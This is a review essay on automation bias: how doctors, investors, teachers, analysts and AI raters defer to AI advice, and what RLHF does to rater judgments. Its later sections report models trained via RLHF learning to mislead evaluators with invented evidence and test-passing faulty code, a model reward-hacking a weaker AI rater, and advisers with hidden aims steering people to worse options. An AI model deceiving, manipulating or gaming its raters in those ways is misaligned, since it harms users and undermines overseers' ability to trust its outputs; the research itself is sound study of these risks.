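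Professional knowledge and training in AI do not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% in the group with clean recommendations and 73.3% in the group with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Since three of the recommendations were sound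 in both groups, the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, and they cannot be used to calculate a break-even rate. The trial also cannot show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up with 72 doctors, found that those who saw accuracy ratings next to the recommendations scored higher.

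### The adviser's identity and interests

In these experiments the bad advice served nobody's interest. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, instead tested a chatbot with a product to promote. Each investor decided how much to pay into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. If an investor pays in x each period, and a fund takes a commission β from each payment and a share α of the final value, the investor ends up with:

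(x − β) × (1 − α) × growth of the index

Growth is the same in both funds, so which one is better depends only on the fees. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% at the end, and Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone paying in 50 units, A is better however the index performs, because 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68. For someone paying in 100, B is better, with 91.18 against 89.18. B becomes the better fund at about 67 units. The experimenters therefore knew the right answer for every investor, regardless of their appetite for risk.

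The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers told it how much the investor was paying in and which randomly chosen fund to promote, but gave it no arguments to use. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from its instructions, not a lack of ability. The chatbot raised the share of investors who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

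Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of a chatbot that came from their bank. In that version, another participant played the bank, and investors knew that this person's bonus depended on which fund they chose. The chatbot was just as influential as in the version without the bank. Investors had a reason to doubt it, but they did not know which fund would trigger the bonus, so they could not tell in which direction to correct. Disclosing which fund was sponsored might work better.

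Human advisers had less influence than the chatbot, even though they could earn £2.50 by persuading an investor. Ordinary participants acting as advisers raised the share of good choices by about 16 points when they promoted the better fund and lowered it by about 15 when they promoted the worse one. Professional financial advisers did better, but a smaller test with 200 investors suggested that they still had less influence than the chatbot. GPT-5 mini also rated the chatbot's arguments as more persuasive, but the same model had written them.

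The humans and the chatbot wrote different messages, so this comparison cannot show whether people defer to AI because it is AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) kept the advice identical and changed only its stated source. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grader. A list next to the work stated which of its five parts were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, for which the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion too harsh, while others saw work with only one correct part, for which the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

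When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark under the colleague label and 1.58 points under the AI label. The raw averages differ by about 14%, but Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the suggestion was too lenient, the gap was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate for lenient suggestions is imprecise, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions. However, a combined test did find that the label's effect depended on whether the suggestion was too harsh or too lenient.

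These results count against the idea that people simply trust machines more than colleagues. Accepting the suggested 5 would have left a teacher three points below the fair mark. On average, teachers removed only about half of this harsh error, even when they thought the mark came from a colleague. They removed less of the lenient error, whatever the label. Most of the remaining error therefore has nothing to do with AI. Teachers may have been influenced by seeing any number at all, and some may have disagreed with the scoring list. A group that saw no suggested mark would have helped separate these explanations.

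Goulas and colleagues think teachers leave a harsh AI's marks unchanged because its harshness makes it seem competent. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked teachers for their opinions of the grader only after the marking was done, and teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations. The label seemed to matter more for teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. These differences are uncertain, but they give a school no reason to assume that the staff who are most confident with technology will be the best reviewers.

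### When following the system gives the better result

The same experiments also give evidence for using AI advice. The table applies the break-even calculation to the experiments that measured people's accuracy without advice.

| Experiment | Right without advice | Right with good advice | Right with bad advice | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 64% |
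| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 69% |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% |
| Greubel and colleagues, neutral chatbot | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 45% |
| Greubel and colleagues, bank's chatbot | 63.7% | 90.0% | 35.2% | 48% |
| Greubel and colleagues, human lay adviser | 63.7% | 80.1% | 48.8% | 52% |

In the first puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot would have lowered average accuracy only if the chatbot had been wrong more than about 64% of the time. It was wrong about half the time, and people with access did better on average than people without it. This break-even error rate was lower when people had a bonus and feedback, mainly because they solved more problems by themselves, so bad advice could lower their accuracy more. A skilled and motivated reviewer should therefore demand a better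 system than an unskilled reviewer should.

If the chatbot had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 69% of the problems right. Copying every answer would have given them 95%. On tasks like these, with a good model, failing to consult it would cause far more mistakes than deferring to it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

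People may also do worse than a system even when they can see its output. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 American online workers to estimate the chance that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested or fail to appear in court. Each participant judged 25 defendants, and some participants also saw a computed risk score. All the defendants had in fact been released, so the researchers knew the outcomes. They rewarded each estimate by the formula 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or failed to appear and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 50% always earns 0.75, while an estimate of 0% earns 1 if the outcome is 0 and nothing if the outcome is 1.

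Given one defendant who violated the terms of release and one who did not, the score would rank the violator as riskier only about 67% of the time. Participants who saw it still made less accurate estimates than the score itself. They were also poor judges of their own work, and the more confident participants tended to perform worse. Participants were 36.4% more likely to depart from the score towards higher risk when the defendant was Black.

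Green and Chen also measured how strongly the score influenced people. They defined influence as (t − c) / (r − c), where c is the average estimate for a defendant without the score, t is the average estimate with it, and r is the score. For example, if people estimate 30% without the score and 40% after seeing a score of 50%, the influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than the average estimate without it, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants. The same participants also made avoidable errors by departing from the score.

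The set-up favoured the score, because the participants knew only the five facts it used, plus the defendant's race and gender. They were also laypeople, and a judge who has heard the defendant may know more. But psychologists found a similar pattern among professionals long before machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as reoffending or success in training. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that a formula could beat experts even if it gave every factor the same weight. A person's judgment of the same facts varies with mood, fatigue and whatever happens to stand out, but a formula's result does not.

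Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, as they do every week, but an observer knows they have just broken a leg. The observer should override the formula, because the fact is decisive and the formula cannot take it into account. Dawes, Faust and Meehl later warned that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many. A reviewer who follows this advice would defer by default and override only for a specific, checkable fact, which is stricter than a general right to disagree.

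More recent experiments with AI show similar results on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. This shortfall was small but statistically significant, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. AI has improved since these experiments, so there are probably now more tasks where involving a person lowers accuracy.

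Combining people with an AI can still succeed if the AI is used to direct human effort. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists either read mammograms in pairs, as is standard, or worked with an AI. The AI estimated the risk of cancer in each scan and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two. The AI-supported readers found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the standard pairs, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

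The obvious danger in such a scheme is an error of omission, where a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the AI rated the scan as low-risk. Some of those tumours would be found between screenings. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance but gives no sign that radiologists were missing more. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it cannot show how often radiologists deferred to the AI, or whether they would have found even more cancers if they had never deferred. It does show that the overall result can be better even with some deference.

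These findings suggest different arrangements for different tasks. Following the system makes most sense for repeated predictions from recorded facts, where an office can measure the outcomes and the reviewer knows little that the system does not. Combining the two judgments is more promising where the person is the better judge or has information the system lacks, as the emergency doctors did in the audit of their admission decisions. Where cases vary greatly in difficulty, the office may gain most by having the system allocate the reviewers' time, as long as someone also checks a sample of the cases it rates as easy.

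### Rare errors, small stakes and strategic advice

Laboratory experiments include far more errors than most working systems make. In the puzzle experiments about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and the doctors given flawed recommendations saw errors in three of their six cases. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases has less practice at noticing errors and more reason to stop looking, so these experiments may overstate how many errors people catch at work. They may also be unfair to the participants, because someone who has found ChatGPT usually reliable has some reason to trust it and could not know that an experimenter had tampered with it.

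Planted errors are also often easier to spot than natural ones, so a reviewer who catches most planted errors may miss many natural ones. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, which made the mistaken mark easy to find. Goulas and colleagues chose this design to separate reluctance to overrule the AI from inability to see its mistake.

The stakes were low too. In the fund experiment, the worse fund cost an investor who paid in the full 100 units an average of only about 6 pence. The teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, whatever mark they gave, and the doctors' patients were fictitious. Higher stakes might make people more careful, as the bonus and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but they might also make people more afraid of overruling a system that turns out to be right.

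None of these laboratory tasks lasted much more than an hour, and each teacher marked a single piece of work. Such tasks can show how people respond to advice from an unfamiliar system, but not how they respond after a year in which it has nearly always been right. The Swedish trial is closer to ordinary work because it involved real patients and naturally occurring errors.

Deliberately misleading advice is the hardest kind to reproduce in an experiment. In most of these experiments, errors were distributed randomly across cases, so an average error rate describes the danger well. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot did try to mislead people, but only because its instructions specified which fund to promote, and each investor used it only once. An adviser with a continuing aim could be honest in most cases and mislead only when doing so served that aim.

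Suppose their neutral chatbot advises 95 clients with £1,000 each and five with £100,000 each, and promotes the worse fund only to the wealthy five. If people respond as they did in the experiment, the share of clients choosing the better fund would rise from 64% without advice to about 85%, so an audit that counts clients would report a clear success. But the share of money going into that fund would fall from 64% to about 43%.

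## Experiments on judgment calls without a single right answer

Many decisions that need evaluative judgment have more than one defensible answer, unlike a choice between two otherwise identical funds, where picking the more expensive one is a mistake. A statistician may have to choose between two reasonable ways of measuring productivity, or a grant officer may have to decide whether an idea is original enough to fund. Researchers cannot count overreliance or underreliance when no answer is wrong, because both counts depend on telling right answers from wrong ones.

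The agreement rate is not much help either, because a person and an AI may prefer the same option for the same good reasons. Researchers therefore randomise which option the AI favours. Suppose half of the participants work with an AI that favours option A and the other half with one that favours option B. The two groups are otherwise alike, so the AI's influence is the difference between them:

P(choose A | AI favours A) − P(choose A | AI favours B)

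The influence is zero if people ignore the AI and 100 percentage points if they always follow it. If the AI favours A and B equally often, the agreement rate (the share of choices that match the AI's preference) is 50% plus half the influence, so a rate of 50% means no influence.

Psychologists used this design long before AI agents existed. The magazine The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with altered prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the altered prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment.

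### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption in a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of programmes or treatments, and each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms that chose to enrol, and each participant had to recommend either extending it to every farm or discontinuing it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%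 before it would extend the service.

The analysis required five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare changes over time ("difference-in-differences") |
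| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to average the farms | Weight by production | Count each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

Choices like these can decide the outcome. Suppose nine small farms each gain 6% from the service, and one large farm, which grows 60% of the crop, gains nothing. If each farm counts equally, the average gain is 5.4% and the service passes the board's test. If farms count by production, the average gain is 2.4% and it fails. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the average gain per farm and the second measures the average gain per unit of crop.

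For each participant and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, which the researchers call its lean. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's position.

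On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. The table gives the four effects the researchers had registered for testing. Each p-value is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the agent's lean made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
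| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side one had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The first effect means that about 72 of every 100 analytical decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently, assuming nobody picked an option just to contradict the agent. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless and matched the agent by luck about half the time, which gives the 86% agreement rate.

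The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 35 points, so the agent may have had anywhere from no direct influence on the recommendation to quite a lot. For recommendations that went against the analyst's own estimate, the same rough calculation gives −5 to 51 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

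But the agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, through the choices that produced the estimate. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the leans on the four analytical decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's advice on the last question and still make the recommendation that the earlier coin flips had made more likely. A manager who asks for human sign-off only on the final recommendation would miss this influence.

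Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other one. Given the 53-point effect, this implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when the agent agreed with them. This estimate probably rests on few cases, because in 77% of decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

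凤凰网 also reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 people, the trial could detect only large differences of this kind. Just under a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less, and they knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. An agricultural economist with firm views on yield per hectare might have been harder to influence.

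The trial probably overstates how much an ordinary agent would steer people, because the hidden instructions made the agent an advocate. The trial also used a single task with artificial data, and the researchers chose decisions on which both options were reasonable, so changing one's mind had little downside. They registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun, so registration gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results. An effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on such choices, but the smaller estimates might.

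### Whose recommendation was it?

After the task, the participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, participants who always followed the agent's leaning were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

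These figures do not show that people were hiding anything. Someone who has to justify using difference-in-differences will naturally discuss the method and may see no reason to say who suggested it. The 77% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often analysts would have used the same arguments on their own, since statisticians tend to defend a standard method with the same arguments. The near-verbatim passages are better evidence that the arguments came from the agent.

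The silence still matters to readers of the analysis. A board that receives a signed, competently reasoned report will take it as one expert's judgment. It cannot tell that a different coin flip would have produced an equally competent report for the opposite policy. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Any office that audits its reviewers by reading their written reasons has the same problem.

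### Fewer defects and the same choices every time

The agent also seems to have improved the work. The researchers compared these analyses with those of 11 people who chose not to use it. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

The gap in defects is probably too large to be luck, even though 55% of 11 is only six people. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to work alone, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The people who declined the agent may have been weaker programmers or less interested in the task. Or they may have been confident experts who preferred their own methods, in which case the comparison would understate the agent's benefit. All three researchers did the work at or with the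 company that sells the agent. The main result is unlikely to help sell the agent, but the finding on quality could, so a randomised comparison by independent researchers would be particularly useful.

If the benefit is real, it makes the agent's influence harder to notice. A colleague who checks the analysis for mistakes will find fewer and may conclude that the judgment behind it is sound too. As KIberblick points out, reviewers who look only for errors cannot detect that the agent chose between two valid options, because neither choice is an error.

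An ordinary agent also has preferences, though they aren't assigned by coin flip. When the researchers ran the task in simulations with an unmodified agent, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations, so an agent choosing at random would produce any particular one in about 3% of runs. If many teams use the same agent and follow it as readily as these analysts did, their studies will tend to agree, and readers may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues worry about this in science and policy, including in AI safety research.

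Human analysts can have political preferences as well as preferences for particular statistical methods. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares coding agents with human research teams that analysed the same social-science question. Teams with anti-immigration views tended to choose different measures and sets of countries from teams with pro-immigration views, and their estimates shifted in the direction of their politics. Adding an anti-immigration belief to two coding agents' instructions barely changed their average estimates, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. A belief stated in a prompt may have less influence than one a person has held for years, but the result suggests that following an agent could remove some political bias from research. It would also reduce the variety of analyses. When human teams disagree, readers can see how far a result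 depends on the analysts' choices, which they could not see from a hundred runs of one agent.

### Is being persuaded a form of deference?

Suppose an analyst hears that difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between farms, considers whether that matters here, and agrees. The analyst has weighed the case and so has not deferred. Experts often adopt good arguments from colleagues, and people don't consider that a failure of judgment. On a close question, one sound argument may settle the choice. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants "were persuaded or went along".

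An analyst who weighs arguments can catch a bad one, but in this trial the agent made a reasonable case every time. It rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose differently, so even a careful analyst heard mostly one side. The analyst's choice then depended on the coin, which carries no information about the farms. When both options are defensible, a persuaded reviewer may therefore add as little independent judgment as one who defers.

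The trial cannot separate persuasion from deference, because the agent's preference always came with its arguments. Another experiment could show everyone the same arguments for both options and randomise only which option the agent endorses. If people still followed the endorsement, the arguments could not explain why. Researchers could also vary the quality of the arguments, since people who weigh them should be less swayed by poor ones. In 39% of decisions, analysts took no position and asked for no alternatives, which suggests that some of them simply went along, although a person can think hard about an argument without typing anything.

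An analyst who feels well advised by an AI has little evidence that the advice was fair. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and they multiplied the odds that people preferred it by about five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two kinds of adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

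Where the right answers are known, signal detection theory offers another way to study the question. Psychologists use it to separate how well people tell good cases from bad ones, called sensitivity or d′, from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(share of good cases accepted) − z(share of bad cases accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, which gives a d′ of 1.1. With AI advice, the reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 57% of the bad ones. The d′ is still 1.1, so the advice has made the reviewer more lenient but no better at telling good proposals from bad ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern among lay participants. AI that recommended an answer made them more willing to say yes, but no better at telling the cases apart than AI that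 helped them examine competing hypotheses.

People can raise their d′ by copying an accurate system, so a rise would not prove that they had weighed the arguments. Researchers could learn more by giving one group the AI's recommendation alone and another group the same recommendation with reasons. If people use the reasons to judge the case, the second group should make better decisions.

### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

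Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, made that comparison with real proposals. The researchers, from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington among others, worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the first round of a 2024 competition on health equity, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 proposals met the minimum standard. Some criteria were factual and others required personal judgment. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or the same recommendation with a written rationale.

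The experiment randomised whether people saw the AI's recommendation and in what form, but not the recommendation itself. This design also measures the AI's influence without needing a right answer, because the screeners who worked alone show how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that across 3,002 decisions, screeners who saw the recommendation were 19 percentage points more likely to match it. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection.

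Screeners who saw the AI's rationale followed it 12 points more often when it rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, but the rationale made no significant difference when the AI rejected one on factual criteria. The effect on subjective criteria held for both experts and non-experts. One likely reason is that screeners can check a factual claim against the application, but have no similar way to check a fluent paragraph on why an idea lacks originality. Mouse-tracking data fit this explanation. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual objections overrode them more often, especially when they had the rationale. But the researchers did not assign people to click more, so these screeners may already have had doubts.

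Lane and colleagues judged the quality of the decisions by comparing them with an expert panel's in-depth evaluations. In the 2025 version, AI recommendations led to better decisions than no advice, with or without a rationale, and the rationale added no benefit. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. Screeners who read a rationale were more likely to follow the AI in rejecting proposals that the panel would have advanced, and less likely to override it when it was wrong. Rejecting a strong proposal is a serious mistake at the first stage because later judges will never see it, whereas they will review a weak proposal that gets through.

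The panel's view is only a substitute for a right answer, because experts can also misjudge an unusual idea, and the quality of a creative proposal may remain unclear even after someone has carried it out. The screeners were also working quickly through many proposals, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so a newer one might give more helpful reasons. Still, both groups saw the same recommendations, and the rationale changed people's decisions without bringing them closer to the panel's, so any persuasion came from something other than the merits the panel saw.

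The result also counts against a common view that explanations are a safeguard. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model produces its recommendation and its rationale the same way, by generating plausible text. The rationale is therefore not a reliable account of how the model reached the recommendation. It can still be useful if it includes a fact that the reviewer can check.

### Keeping the choice visible

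Herdağdelen and colleagues want ways to measure how much experts defer to AI and to help them notice when they do. According to KIberblick's summary of their suggestions, people should mark decision points as they work and state their assumptions, while agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Organisations should decide which choices need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them. The trial did not test these proposals, and trials of similar techniques have had mixed results.

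In the trial, analysts who had already taken a side abandoned it in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, so asking people for their view first may not protect that view. A written note of the first view would at least show that they changed their mind and let someone ask why.

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers writing scientific papers briefly note, as they work, which decisions AI influenced, so that other people can check them. Under journals' current disclosure rules, readers learn only that a researcher used AI. Turner suggests standing instructions that make the agent point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to say how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. In the farming task, that would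 mean telling the board what each way of averaging the farms implies and letting the board decide whether the large farms should count for more.

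## Experiments on people who supervise and train AI models

When people rate a language model's outputs during training, their mistakes can affect everyone who later uses the model, because the developer trains it on those ratings.

### How a rating changes the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train AI models on people's judgments. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, because asking a person to rate every answer would cost too much. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

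Suppose a user asks when the founder of a local museum died. The right answer is 1871, and the model sometimes replies, "Probably 1871, though the parish record is damaged." At other times it replies, "1874, according to the obituary in the county newspaper", although no such obituary exists. Raters have three minutes and no access to the archive, so they go by how the answers sound, and 60% of them prefer the second. A standard reward model turns that preference into a difference in score:

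score of the convincing answer − score of the correct answer = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that limit and training runs to its optimum, the odds that the model gives the convincing answer rather than the correct one become:

new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the convincing answer by about 58. A model that gave that answer in 20% of attempts before training would give it in more than 90% afterwards. In a benefits office, a 60–40 split among officers would lead to mistakes in 60% of such cases, but training on the same split can lead a model to make the mistake nearly every time.

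Raters' deference damages training when it is selective, so that they reward confidence, detail or a citation instead of correctness. This can happen even when a rater must choose between two answers from the same model, because the rater can defer to the one that sounds more authoritative. If raters approved every answer simply because the model gave it, all answers would earn the same score and the ratings would provide no training signal.

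### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF has this effect on real evaluators. They trained small models of the time to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people accepted wrong ones.

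| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

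Correctness barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the programs from after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Before RLHF, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterward they could pass all of the student's tests. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics.

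The evidence later turned out to be weaker than it looked. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes how Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model in training received so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the text provided. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer base model and made a few smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

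They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. The acceptance rates that Wen and colleagues measured are therefore still evidence of how people respond to a model that has learned to persuade, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

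Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the loop in a newer experiment without these flaws, although their rater was an AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics and used a smaller, weaker Gemini model to rate its solutions. The ratings kept rising, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The rater never changed, but the model in training came to make the kinds of mistakes that the rater missed. They could see the peak because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training. A developer without one would have seen only the rising ratings.

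### Advice from the model under review

Raters can consult an AI for help. In the simplest arrangement, which researchers call consultancy, a single untrusted model argues for an answer and the rater decides whether to believe it. More complex methods are worth using only if they beat this baseline.

In many experiments, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer to argue for half the time, so a rater who always defers scores 50%, which is easy to beat. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, a rater who always defers scores 75%.

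In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, before and after questioning a chatbot. The researchers told them that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that its own answer was right on exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before consulting it. After questioning it for about seven minutes per question, they were right 71% of the time, below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

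The chatbot's answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people ended up right in 72 of them. But they ended up wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where the chatbot was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Those strategies would work less well against a model whose mistakes were consistent.

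Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards its preferred answer than the other half did, and they were right more often when the chatbot was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

In the second study, people had more time and could use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert to useful research.

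Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong and even when a correct answer earned them $15. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took each claim they confirmed as support for GPT-4's conclusion. For example, a legal argument can cite a real rule but misapply it, so a reader who looks up the rule and finds it will trust the argument more.

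Ten other people answered the same questions by web search alone and scored 73%. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, though a group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answers did harm. The group's answers could still have been more useful to a developer than their average score suggests. If their errors were independent of GPT-4's, a person and GPT-4 would agree on about 62% of the questions, and those answers would be right 89% of the time. GPT-4 would be right on only about 53% of the rest, so the developer would know to send those questions to an expert. Recchia and colleagues did not test combining the answers in this way.

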